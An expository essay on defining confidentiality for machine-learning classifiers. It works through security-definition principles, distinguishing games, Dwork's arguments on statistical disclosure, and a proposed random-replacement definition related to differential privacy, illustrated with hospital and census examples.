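# Defining confidentiality for machine-learning systems

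## What do security definitions protect, and what does a classifier give away?

In information security, confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for instance chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It learns from examples that people have labelled. The trained program usually holds no copy of those examples, but its behaviour depends on them, so someone who studies the program may learn something about the patients whose X-rays it learned from.

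A definition of confidentiality for machine learning must specify how much an outsider may learn before the protection has failed. One candidate definition compares the real classifier with a hypothetical one trained on the same data, except that a random example replaces one of the originals. The real classifier meets the definition if an outsider who studies it learns no more about the replaced example than they would from studying the hypothetical one.

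### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually group their aims under three properties. The *information security* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary quotes the definitions in US federal law. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and the law counts safeguards for people's privacy and for information that a business owns as part of this. Availability means ensuring "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

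A hospital can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability without losing the other two. A receptionist who reads a celebrity's file breaks confidentiality, and a colleague who alters a drug dose in the file breaks integrity. Ross Anderson describes a real loss of availability in *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of his textbook. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware infected machines in several British hospitals, which closed their networks to contain it. They then had to close their emergency departments because X-rays reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town.

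NIST's *confidentiality* entry collects over a dozen official definitions from various publications. One requires only that unauthorised parties "cannot view the data", while others have a different requirement, that sensitive information not be disclosed to them. Anderson imagines a private detective who watches someone exchange encrypted messages with a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. The detective never views the data but still learns that the person is probably a patient.

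The legal definition also refers to personal privacy, which is different from confidentiality. Confidentiality means keeping chosen information from unauthorised parties, whereas privacy concerns the interests of the people whom the data describe. A chemical company's formulas can be confidential although they describe nobody. People can also have a privacy complaint when nothing has leaked. For example, *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) mentions that DeepMind used British health service records for purposes beyond direct patient care.

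Sources disagree about how privacy relates to confidentiality. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, tells writers of internet standards not to treat the two words as synonyms, since privacy is "a reason for security rather than a kind of security". Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Data Security*, associate confidentiality mainly with an organisation's data, and add that privacy takes more than secrecy, because law and policy also govern what an organisation may collect. In Gong's lecture slides, *Training/Testing Data Privacy*, confidentiality is the broader concept and privacy is the part that concerns sensitive information about people. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) equates the two. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend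 to write "privacy" where other security specialists would write "confidentiality". A paper on "privacy attacks" against classifiers is therefore often about confidentiality. Shirey's distinction is the most useful of these for classifiers, because it separates what an observer can learn from whom that knowledge would hurt.

### What a security definition has to specify

"Confidential" means little without a definition that names the asset being protected, the access available to the adversary (whoever tries to defeat the protection), and what counts as failure. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, give the general form of a security definition: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break".

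Security definitions are easy to get wrong. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and a common first answer is that no adversary can find the secret key. This protects the wrong asset, since a scheme that ignored the key and sent the message in plain text would pass. The students then propose that no adversary can recover the entire message. The asset is now right, but the failure condition is too lax, because a scheme could expose 90% of an employment contract, salary included, and still pass. Requiring that no adversary can learn any single character is still too weak, since the scheme could reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell settle on a much stronger condition, that no adversary can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form.

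Mistakes about access are harder to spot. Attackers recovered keys from smart cards running encryption schemes with security proofs by measuring how much power the cards drew. The proofs were correct, but they covered only adversaries who could not measure power. Katz and Lindell therefore allow a definition to make assumptions about the adversary's abilities, but never about its strategy.

Unlike ordinary risk estimates, security definitions consider the worst case, because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do. As Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, an accident might trigger a certain failure one time in a million, while an attacker who controls the route to that failure can trigger it every time.

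Usefulness is a separate requirement from security. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security from completeness, which means that a system behaves as it should when nobody is attacking it. Both are needed, because a classifier that answers "pneumonia" to every image, whatever its training data, keeps those data perfectly confidential but is useless.

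### How a classifier comes out of its data

A training entry is one record in the training set, usually an input with its label, such as an X-ray with the doctor's finding. The population is the distribution that the developers assume the entries come from, such as X-rays of all the patients a hospital of this kind might see. The training algorithm A turns a training set D into a model, written A(D).

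De Cristofaro describes how training usually works. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In a neural network, these are the weights on the connections between simple processing units. The algorithm picks an example, or a small batch of them, and computes the model's prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct label, and the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss. It repeats these steps with more examples until the loss is small enough. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

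Training uses random starting weights and a random choice of examples at each step, so two runs on the same X-rays will generally produce different models. A(D) therefore has a probability distribution over models, and the model that a hospital publishes is one draw from it. The useful question about a patient's record is whether it changed this distribution, because any single model might have been different even with the record included.

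Given a new image, the trained classifier computes a confidence score for each category. By the usual convention, every score lies between 0 and 1, the scores add up to 1, and the category with the highest score is the predicted label (*Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy*, 2021). An X-ray with scores of 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 for no pneumonia gets the label "pneumonia".

An observer is anyone who tries to learn about the training data from the model, and observers differ in what they can see:

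- With label-only access, the observer submits images and gets back the predicted label. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of formal definitions in this area, give some spam filters as an example.
- With access to confidence scores, the observer can also tell a 0.93 from a 0.51, although both images carry the same label. Commercial prediction services commonly return scores; in 2020, by De Cristofaro's account, a typical image classification service charged $1 to $10 per thousand queries.
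- With access to all the parameters, the observer can run any computation on the model at all. Anyone who has downloaded the model, or has it on a phone, may be in this position.

Each level includes the ones above it in the list, since a person with the parameters can compute the scores and a person with the scores can determine the label. The definition must also specify what the observer already knows, which may include the training algorithm, the population, or even every training entry except one.

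The usual terms for what an attacker knows, "black-box" and "white-box", are unreliable. Salem and colleagues use "white-box" for an observer who sees the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use it for an attacker who also knows the training data, and De Cristofaro uses it for one who has some information about either. A claim that a classifier withstands white-box attack is therefore not very informative unless its author lists what the attacker knew.

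The choice of asset matters just as much. In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), confidentiality can apply to the model or its training data. An observer who reads the parameters breaches confidentiality if the model is the secret, but may learn nothing forbidden if the secret is a training entry. The random-replacement definition protects training entries.

### Guessing which data produced the model

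Cryptographers turn questions about leaks into games, and the same method works for classifiers. In a distinguishing game, the observer knows two training sets, D₀ and D₁, which might be identical except for one patient's X-ray. A referee picks one with equal chance, trains a model on it, and gives the observer the agreed access to the model. The observer then has to say which training set the referee used.

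Blind guessing wins half the time. The observer's advantage is the chance of winning minus one half, so it ranges from 0, when the model is no help, to ½, when the observer is always right. Salem and colleagues define advantage as twice this amount, so a perfect observer scores 1. They also catalogue several related games, including membership inference, in which the observer guesses whether a given record was in the training set.

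Suppose training can produce only two models, "heads" and "tails". Training on D₀ is like tossing a fair coin, and training on D₁ is like tossing one that lands heads 80% of the time. The observer's best strategy is to guess D₁ on seeing heads and D₀ on seeing tails. This wins with probability 0.8 if the referee used D₁ and 0.5 if the referee used D₀. The average is 0.65, so the observer's advantage over random guessing is 0.15.

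The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For the two coins, the event "heads" has probability 0.8 under one and 0.5 under the other, and no other event gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.3. The best advantage is half this distance.

This is no accident of the numbers. Any fixed rule for guessing comes down to a set S of models on which the observer will answer "D₁". Write P₀(S) and P₁(S) for the probabilities that training on D₀ and on D₁ produces a model in S. The observer wins if the referee used D₁ and the model is in S, or if the referee used D₀ and the model is outside it:

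Pr[win] = ½ · P₁(S) + ½ · (1 − P₀(S)) = ½ + ½ · (P₁(S) − P₀(S))

The observer wants the set S with the largest gap P₁(S) − P₀(S), and that gap is the total variation distance. (If the widest gap has P₀ larger, the set of models outside S has a gap of the same size with P₁ larger.) Guessing partly at random only mixes such rules, so it cannot beat the best of them. With even odds, the best advantage is therefore half the total variation distance.

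The even odds matter because if the referee used D₁ 99% of the time, an observer could win 99% of the games by always guessing D₁, without looking at the model.

A bound τ on the total variation distance caps the advantage at τ/2 for every observer, including those with methods that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers usually give a weaker guarantee. As Villa and colleagues describe the practice, a system is secure if every *efficient* adversary has a negligible advantage, which leaves out adversaries with unlimited computing power. The formula also gives a lower bound on the distance. If an observer wins 65% of the games in the long run, the distance is at least 0.3, even if nobody can calculate it directly.

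If the bound holds for observers who see all the parameters, it also holds for those who see only scores or labels, because anyone with the parameters can compute these outputs and apply the same rule to them. A bound that holds for observers who see only labels does not necessarily hold for those who see the parameters, since two training sets might produce models that label every image alike but have different weights.

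A published classifier corresponds to a single toss of the coin, and sending it a thousand queries only examines that toss more closely. If the hospital trains again on the same data with fresh randomness and publishes the second model too, the observer gets a second toss. For the two coins above, this raises the total variation distance from 0.30 to 0.39.

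## Why do the general definitions not carry over to machine learning?

The general definition of confidentiality depends on authorisation, which works well for a hospital's patient files. The hospital can encrypt the files, give passwords to the staff who need them, and check that its software enforces the rules. But a classifier trained on those files can reveal a patient's diagnosis even when all of these protections work.

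### Correct answers to authorised users

Statistical databases had this problem long before classifiers did. A statistical database holds confidential records but answers only questions about groups. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork asks what privacy would still require if the encryption and access control were flawless and the database's keeper had only good motives. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes an analyst who knows that a certain Mr X is in a medical database. The analyst asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, and both answers are correct, but if they differ by one, Mr X has the trait. Encrypting the records would not help, because the breach "arises from correct operation of the database".

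A classifier can leak in the same way. Suppose a hospital's model sorts patients into groups by age and symptoms, and its confidence score for pneumonia is the share of training patients in the group who had the disease. In one group, 61 of 200 patients had it, so the score is 0.305. Mr X, a patient in this group, withdraws his record, and the hospital retrains the model. If the new score is 60/199 (about 0.302), he had pneumonia; if it is 61/199 (about 0.307), he did not. In a group with only one training patient, a single query reveals the diagnosis, since the score is 1 if that patient had pneumonia and 0 otherwise.

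Neural networks do not usually store averages this plainly, but they can memorise parts of their training data, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) noted in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. Observers can sometimes use this memorisation to work out whether a record was in the training set.

The keeper of a database might try to spot revealing combinations of questions and refuse to answer them. Dwork and Roth (2013) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that this is unreliable because a refusal can itself be informative, and because detecting the revealing combinations can take an impractical amount of computation. If users can phrase their questions freely enough, there may be no procedure that always detects these combinations.

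*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) describes how the US Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 census and found out how much correct answers can reveal. The Bureau had swapped some households' records to protect them before publishing tables of totals. Its researchers used a small portion of these tables to reconstruct records for individual people, and 91.8% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones on location, sex, age (in narrow bands for adults), race and ethnicity.

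These records had no names, so the researchers matched them with commercial databases. They focused on people who were the only ones of their sex and age band in their census block. When they matched such a person, they got the person's race and ethnicity right 94.6% of the time.

That figure overstates the leak because many blocks are homogeneous. Someone who assumed that every resident belonged to the block's largest racial or ethnic group would often be right without using any individual's record. But this assumption is always wrong for residents outside the largest group, and for them the attack was still right in 89.2% of matches. That accuracy came from the residents' own census forms. A definition of confidentiality for classifiers has to distinguish what can be inferred about a person from their group from what is learned from their own record, and a list of authorised users cannot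 make that distinction.

### Dalenius's goal and the smoker

One possible fix is to treat every inference about a person as a disclosure and forbid all of them. Researchers trace this idea to a 1977 paper by the statistician Tore Dalenius. Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that introduced that term, states this goal as a requirement that a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it.

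Dalenius was less demanding than this. The wording is Dwork's paraphrase, although *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) prints a version of it as a quotation from Dalenius. He defined disclosure as occurring when the published statistics allow someone to determine a person's characteristic "more accurately than is possible without access" to those statistics. He did not think statisticians could eliminate disclosure. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes him as calling that "not operationally feasible", because it would restrict too severely which statistics anyone could publish.

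In symbols, the goal says that for every person i and every property P,

Pr[P(i) | published output] ≈ Pr[P(i)]

so an observer's beliefs about the person should be about the same before and after seeing the output. Dwork offers a comic counterexample in *A Firm Foundation*. An observer who believes that everyone has two left feet consults a database and learns that almost everyone has one left foot and one right. The observer's beliefs about every individual have changed drastically, and nobody has lost any privacy.

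The change can also be harmful. Suppose that people's exact heights are secret, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An observer who already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height, whether or not she is in it.

Dwork proves that something similar can happen with any useful database and practically any secret. Her proof imagines a helper who knows the data and prepares a hint for the observer:

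1. The helper works out the answers that users will get from the database.
2. The helper converts those answers into a string of random-looking bits, as long as the secret.
3. The helper scrambles the secret by flipping each of its bits wherever the string has a 1, and gives the observer the result, with instructions for recreating the string from the answers.

The hint is meaningless without the database, but an observer who has the database can recreate the string and unscramble the secret. The answers must be unpredictable enough to supply the random bits, but a database whose answers everyone could predict would be little use. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent the attack if they stay accurate enough to be useful, because there are methods for extracting the same string from slightly different answers.

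The helper is artificial, since it already knows the secret and makes an effort to pass it on. The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee that holds regardless of what the observer already knows. As *Confidentiality Protection* points out, it may still be possible to limit what an observer with particular background knowledge can infer.

Dwork's *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011) gives the example of a data analysis showing that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, so her insurance premiums rise, whether or not her own data were in the set. She may also benefit if the finding persuades her to quit. Dwork and Roth hold that a smoker's information has not leaked in such a case, because the study's conclusions affect the smoker in the same way whether or not they took part.

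*Confidentiality Protection* bases the example on a real study, which enrolled 187,866 American men in 1952 and linked smoking to deaths from lung cancer. An insurer can use the study's findings to infer that a man born in 1990 who smokes today has a higher risk of lung cancer. This inference cannot depend on his record, because he was born decades after the study enrolled its participants. Under Dalenius's goal, the study still disclosed something about him, and the only way to prevent this would have been to suppress the link between smoking and cancer.

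Suppose an insurer thinks that 2% of smokers get lung cancer, until a study of 100,000 smokers finds that 15,000 of them did. The insurer then raises its estimate to 15% for every smoker in the country. Under Dalenius's goal, the whole rise from 2% to 15% counts as a breach. But without the record of one participant who had cancer, the study would have found 14,999 cases among 99,999 smokers, and the insurer's estimate would have been about 14.999%. That participant's record therefore accounts for only about 0.001 percentage points of the rise.

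Dwork proposed comparing the consequences of publication with and without a person's data, instead of comparing an observer's beliefs before and after publication. The random-replacement definition makes a similar comparison.

The smoker example also applies to classifiers. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* discusses a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to predict people's sexual orientation from facial photographs. Even if no participant's photograph had much effect on the model, anyone could apply it to a stranger's photograph. People who feared this would gain little by refusing to take part, and would have to persuade others to refuse as well. Dwork's approach therefore leaves out a harm that many people would call a loss of privacy. But that harm comes from what the model has learned about the population, and any rule about individual training entries that removed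 it would also stop the model from learning.

### Why encryption can reveal nothing

Cryptographers do require that an observer learn nothing. Katz and Lindell's definition of secure encryption, under which no adversary can compute any function of the message, is very close in form to Dalenius's goal. Dwork's 2006 paper explains why encryption can meet such a standard but a database cannot.

An encrypted message only has to be useful to its intended recipient, who holds the key. The sender loses nothing if it looks like noise to anyone without the key, including any eavesdropper.

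A published classifier has no key that separates its intended users from the people it should keep out. A radiologist who submits an X-ray to the hospital's model gets the same kind of scores as an observer who submits one to learn about the training data, and the two may be the same person. Scores that gave the observer no information would therefore be useless to the radiologist.

The difference also explains why the helper's trick fails against encryption. A helper who knows the data can predict what users will learn from a database and use those answers to scramble a secret. Encrypted text depends on a key, so the helper can't predict what the eavesdropper will see just from knowing the message, and the two share no string that could be used to scramble the secret.

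### Integrity and availability

Papernot and colleagues apply all three classical properties to machine learning. In their scheme, an attack on confidentiality extracts information about the model or its training data. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker has chosen, and an attack on availability prevents users from getting meaningful outputs. They add privacy as a fourth property but discuss it together with confidentiality because attacks on the two are so similar.

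Their version of integrity is broader than the one in US law, because an attacker can control a classifier's output without changing anything the hospital stores. The fast gradient sign method, for example, leaves the model's parameters and training data intact. The attacker only submits an image, as any user may, after shifting every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. Papernot and colleagues report that this caused 89.4% of the altered images to be misclassified by a model with nearly the best accuracy then known on a standard set of handwritten digits.

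A prediction can also be worthless without any attack. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes an insurer's model that classifies patients as having a high risk of cancer, a high risk of diabetes, or a low risk. Given the records of a patient who is only nearsighted, the model must still choose one of these categories.

Researchers responded to altered images with a new integrity property, called pointwise robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a chosen distance η, if

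f(y) = f(x) for every input y within distance η of x.

Suppose a classifier labels a shadow on an X-ray "suspicious" if it is at least 10 mm wide. For a shadow of 10.4 mm, the classifier is robust if η is 0.3 mm but not if η is 0.5 mm, because a shadow of 9.9 mm gets the other label. For shadows very close to 10 mm, it is robust for almost no η, which is unavoidable in a classifier that has to separate two labels. A classifier that labels every shadow "suspicious" is robust for all of them, so robustness, like confidentiality, does not guarantee usefulness.

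TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the safety of self-driving vehicles, has heavily criticized the property. The project's results appear in a collection of notes by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. In the note on formal verification, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan consider whether engineers can prove mathematically that a learned system behaves as it should. For ordinary software, engineers can often work from the design and source code. The design of learning systems determines "how they learn, but not what they will learn", so Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that the traditional formal properties "must be reconceived and redeveloped".

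They do not think that pointwise robustness achieves this. They object that the neighbourhoods are arbitrary. Nobody has a principled way to choose η, and two images can be the same mathematical distance from an original even though one looks identical to it and the other looks obviously altered. A fixed distance therefore does not identify the images that should get the same label. Engineers also cannot check every input in advance, because they cannot predict everything that a car's camera will see.

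Their other main complaint is that the adversary is unrealistic. Pointwise robustness applies to an attacker who receives an image and has to alter it too slightly for a human to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign instead. An attack that Papernot and colleagues describe supports this criticism. Researchers printed a pattern on glasses frames, and a face-recognition system misidentified whoever wore them. The frames were in plain view, so a guarantee about imperceptible changes would not have applied.

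These are good objections to pointwise robustness, but they do not show that the legal definition of integrity would have worked better, since that definition does not cover altered inputs. Khlaaf and Ryan also overstate the lack of alternatives. In 2020 they called pointwise robustness the only specification available for machine learning, but Papernot and colleagues had discussed differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect an output, in 2016.

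Availability also changes meaning. Papernot and colleagues call it "ill defined" for a model on its own, and say that attackers can reduce a system's quality, its speed, or people's access to it. The ordinary definition covers speed and access, but it fits quality less easily. For example, a hospital's server might answer every request within a second, but with useless answers because someone has tampered with the training data.

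A machine-learning form of availability could require that the classifier's error rate stay below some level e even if an attacker alters a fraction β of the training entries. There is a limit to what such a definition can demand. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and a co-author that no training algorithm can guarantee an error rate of e unless

β ≤ e / (1 + e).

For an error rate of 10%, this is 0.1/1.1, so the attacker must control no more than about 9% of the data. Papernot and colleagues list this result under integrity, but the boundary between integrity and availability is hard to draw, since an output that is wrong often enough is also unavailable in practice. Papernot's later paper gives the example of a network controller that relies on a classifier to detect intruders, where an attacker who can manipulate the classifier's predictions may bring down the whole network.

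### Would a longer list of assets be enough?

A security engineer might reply that machine learning doesn't require new definitions. On this view, confidentiality, integrity and availability were always meant to be general, and machine learning only adds more things to protect, such as weights, training entries and predictions.

Work that keeps the classical framework supports this. Papernot and colleagues say that while a model is being trained, the secrecy of its data depends on who can get into the machines that hold the data, which is "a traditional access control problem". Papernot's 2018 paper applies ten long-established principles of computer security to machine learning. One is to check that every request is authorized, which he extends to requests for predictions. Another is to refuse requests by default, so he suggests withholding predictions in which the model has little confidence.

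Copying patient files from the training server is an ordinary breach, and recognizing it as one requires no new theory. Restricting queries also makes attacks harder, but Papernot warns against depending on restricted access. An insider may leak the model, a customer may extract it from a phone, and an outsider may build a working copy from the answers to carefully chosen queries.

A longer list of assets also does not settle what counts as disclosure. Suppose the hospital adds "training entries" to its list. If disclosure means reading an entry, then nothing about Mr X is disclosed when the pneumonia score for his group falls from 0.305 to 0.302, although anyone who sees both scores can infer his diagnosis. If disclosure means learning anything about a patient, the hospital cannot release any useful classifier, because it would reveal something about the health of everyone with similar symptoms.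 The hospital needs a definition between these two.

Villa and colleagues narrow the problem differently. They consider it overkill to treat every training entry as confidential, and propose that developers identify the information that is. Developers could then remove it before training, handle it differently during training, or check each output against a rule that blocks it. This makes sense for a password accidentally included in a collection of web pages, because the model doesn't need to learn it. It helps much less with the pneumonia classifier, which has to learn from the confidential diagnoses. Each of the two sickle-cell counts would also pass if outputs were checked one at a time, and checking them together brings back the difficulties of detecting dangerous combinations.

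In practice, researchers who keep the classical terms already define them differently. When Papernot and colleagues discuss formal privacy guarantees for a finished model, they consider how much the model can expose about its data rather than who had permission to query it, and they express the limit in terms of differential privacy.

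## What exactly does the definition require?

The random-replacement definition requires that an observer learn no more about a patient's record from the real classifier than from the reference model. The reference model is the classifier the hospital would get if it replaced that patient's record with a random one before training.

To state this precisely, let D = (d₁, …, dₙ) be a training set of n entries, and let z be a random entry. Write D[i←z] for the training set that has z in position i and otherwise matches D. Write V(M) for whatever the observer sees of a model M, which may be labels, confidence scores or all the parameters. The exact form of the definition requires that, for every position i and every set S of things the observer might see,

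Pr[V(A(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[V(A(D[i←z])) ∈ S].

The randomness on the left comes only from training, while the randomness on the right also comes from the choice of z. The equation requires the observer's view to have the same distribution in both cases, but the two models need not be identical.

The approximate form allows a small difference, τ:

|Pr[V(A(D)) ∈ S] − Pr[V(A(D[i←z])) ∈ S]| ≤ τ.

The total variation distance between the two views is at most τ, so the observer's advantage in telling them apart is at most τ/2. The exact form is the case τ = 0.

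### A majority vote of 101 records

Suppose a hospital has 101 records, each labelled "yes" or "no" for some disease. Its classifier ignores its input and always outputs the most common label in the records. Mr X's label is "yes", and the other 100 labels are split evenly, so his label determines the classifier's output.

The real classifier always outputs "yes", and an observer who knows the other 100 labels can work out Mr X's. In the reference model, a fair coin toss sets the deciding label, so the classifier outputs "yes" half the time. The distance between the two is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

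The reference model also reveals the deciding label, but that label came from the coin and has nothing to do with Mr X. An observer who gave him a 0.5 chance of having the disease before seeing the report would still do so afterwards.

Now suppose the hospital flips the classifier's report with probability 0.25. The real classifier then reports "yes" with probability 0.75. The reference model reports "yes" with probability 0.75 if the coin lands on "yes" and 0.25 if it lands on "no", which averages to 0.5, so the distance is 0.25. An observer who sees "yes" raises their estimate of the probability that Mr X has the disease from 0.5 to 0.75, but can no longer be sure. The drawback is that the classifier reports the minority label a quarter of the time.

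If the other 100 labels split 70/30 in favour of "yes", the majority is "yes" whatever Mr X's label is, so the hospital doesn't need to flip anything. The distance is 0, and nothing about him leaks. The same training algorithm can therefore expose a patient completely in one hospital and not at all in another.

### What the observer believes

The definition can also be read as requiring that the observer reach the same conclusion about the original entry whether or not the hospital replaced it.

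Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain this idea with a census. Jessie, a 52-year-old woman, fills in her census form. In an alternative world, the US Census Bureau replaces her form with one it chose in advance, such as a 60-year-old man's, before it computes any statistics. People may still draw conclusions about Jessie from those statistics, for example from the make-up of her neighbourhood, but her answers cannot have contributed to those conclusions. Kifer and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on her answers.

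Comparing conclusions directly is difficult. Suppose the Bureau publishes the number of 52-year-old women, which is 523 with Jessie's form and 522 without it. What an observer can learn about Jessie from 523 depends on what the observer already knows, and economists and statisticians would disagree about what to assume, as Kifer and colleagues point out. They avoid this problem by making the published number random, so that 523 could appear with or without Jessie's form, and comparing how likely it is in each case. The random-replacement definition compares distributions for the same reason.

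The two readings are equivalent in the exact case. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, model the observer as someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Take an observer who knows every entry except the one in position i. Let b(x) be the observer's initial belief that this entry is x, and let Pₓ(m) be the probability of seeing m if it is. After seeing m, the observer's belief that the entry is x becomes

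b(x) · Pₓ(m) / R(m), where R(m) = Σ_y b(y) · P_y(m).

In the reference world, the original entry has no effect on what the observer sees, so the belief stays at b(x). If the exact form holds for every value the entry could have, then Pₓ(m) is the same for every x, and the belief stays at b(x) in the real world too. Conversely, if nothing the observer might see can change the belief, then Pₓ(m) must be the same for every x the observer thinks possible.

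An observer who doesn't know the other entries may still change their mind about Mr X, as the insurer did about smokers. The definition allows this, because the change would be the same in both worlds.

In the approximate case, the two readings agree only on average. Suppose the observer's initial beliefs match the distribution of the random replacement. R(m) is then the probability of seeing m from the reference model, and a little algebra gives

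Σₘ R(m) · (distance between beliefs before and after seeing m) = Σₓ b(x) · (distance between Pₓ and R).

The left side is the average change in belief, and the right side is the average distance between the real classifier and the reference model. Both are 0.25 when the hospital flips its report with probability 0.25, since the observer's belief moves from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25.

A small average difference can hide serious harm to one person. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe an algorithm that picks one person at random and publishes that person's record in full. With 10,000 patients, replacing Mr X's record makes a difference only if the algorithm picks him, so the distance is at most 1/10,000. But the algorithm always exposes some patient's entire record.

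A smaller τ would not help much. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith point out, if τ were far below 1/n, even replacing all n entries would hardly change the output, so the output could not be very informative. For 10,000 records, the smallest useful values of τ are therefore large enough to permit this algorithm. Differential privacy in its basic form avoids this serious weakness of total variation distance by limiting the ratio between the two probabilities instead of the difference.

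### What counts as one entry

So far an entry has been one patient's record. If Mr X had six X-rays at the hospital and each is a separate entry, replacing one leaves the other five in place. The reference model may then reveal almost as much about him as the real classifier does, so comparing the two would not expose the leak. To protect him as a person, the hospital has to treat all six as a single entry. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) calls this "user-level" protection, and it is the standard choice in differential privacy.

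An entry can also be smaller than a record. If the X-rays are public and only the diagnoses are secret, the hospital might count just the diagnosis, which is the record's label, as the entry. "Label DP", a version of differential privacy, similarly assumes that everything in a record except the label is public.

Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, make the protected unit a piece of text. Their definition requires that a model trained on text containing a secret, such as a social security number, be hard to tell apart from one trained on the same text with the secret replaced by a generic placeholder. They argue that most of an email is not confidential, so protecting all of it would make the model worse for no good reason. They want to hide a person's social security number, but don't mind revealing that somebody typed one.

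The smaller unit makes the definition much easier to meet. A developer who finds every secret and masks it before training satisfies Zhao and colleagues' definition perfectly, because the two training sets become identical. But the trained model may still reveal everything else in the email. Zhao and colleagues also handle secrets that appear in several places by replacing a whole list of them at once.

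*Practical Considerations* objects to smaller units because somebody has to argue, for each new system, that the unit matches what people expect to be private. Differential privacy was appealing partly because it would make such arguments unnecessary. But the argument is hard to avoid for a classifier, since even "one person" can be the wrong unit when a patient's record reveals something about their relatives.

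### Where the random entry comes from

"Random" is ambiguous until someone specifies the distribution from which the replacement is drawn. The hospital could draw from the population, replacing Mr X's X-ray and diagnosis with another patient's. It could instead use uniform noise, which for an image means giving every pixel a random brightness. Or it could keep Mr X's X-ray and randomise only the diagnosis.

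When the replacement is a draw from the population, the distance depends on how unusual the patient is. Suppose 70% of the population has the label "yes", and the other 100 labels in the majority-vote example still split 50/50. The reference model then reports "yes" with probability 0.7. The distance is 0.3 if Mr X's label is "yes" and 0.7 if it is "no". A patient with the common label is closer to the reference model because the replacement usually has the same label.

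Replacing Mr X's image with uniform noise makes the comparison harder to interpret. Random dots look nothing like a real X-ray, so training on them may change the network in ways that no patient's image would. The measured distance would then include the effect of adding the noise as well as the effect of removing Mr X's image.

Randomising only the label protects Mr X's diagnosis but not the fact that he was a patient. Both classifiers train on his X-ray, so an observer who finds signs of it in the real classifier will probably find them in the reference one too. This level of protection might be acceptable for a general hospital, but not for a clinic where attendance itself is sensitive.

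If the approximate form holds for every value that the original entry could have, the exact probabilities of those values have only a limited effect. Any two possible values of Mr X's entry give classifiers within τ of the same reference model, so the two classifiers are within 2τ of each other. Any other way of choosing among those values therefore gives a distance of at most 2τ. If the guarantee covers only changes to the label, this bound does not apply to changes to the X-ray.

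### What the observer knows

The formal definition fixes the training set D, which amounts to assuming that the observer knows every entry except the one in question. This is a strong assumption, but a common one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which studies attacks on a widely used type of classifier, adopts differential privacy because its guarantees hold even against an attacker who:

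- knows almost all of the training data;
- knows the training algorithm, apart from its random choices;
- has unlimited access to the finished classifier;
- could tamper with almost all of the data before training.

Hospitals often assume a less capable attacker. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of lecture notes, describes a hypothetical hospital that publishes a model for predicting which patients will need intensive care. The hospital assumes that an attacker can read all the model's parameters, has medical datasets from other institutions, and knows roughly how old the patients are, but cannot get any of the hospital's own patient records. That last assumption may be true when the hospital publishes the model, but the model stays public, and a later theft of records would make the assumption false.

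The majority-vote example shows how much the observer's prior knowledge matters. Suppose the hospital adds no noise, and the observer knows only that each of the other 100 labels is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If Mr X's label is "yes", the classifier outputs "yes" whenever at least 50 of the others are "yes", which has a probability of about 0.54. An observer who sees "yes" therefore raises their belief that Mr X's label is "yes" from 0.5 to only about 0.54. But an observer who already knows that exactly 50 of the others are "yes" can determine Mr X's label with certainty from the output.

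Zhao and colleagues have a version of their definition for observers with incomplete knowledge. It treats the secret as a random draw from a known distribution and compares it with a fixed placeholder. The random-replacement definition instead fixes the secret and draws the replacement at random.

In the formal statement above, the observer sees the reference model but doesn't know z, the random replacement entry that went into it. The definition could also let the observer know z. This would make the requirement stricter, since the observer could always ignore the extra information.

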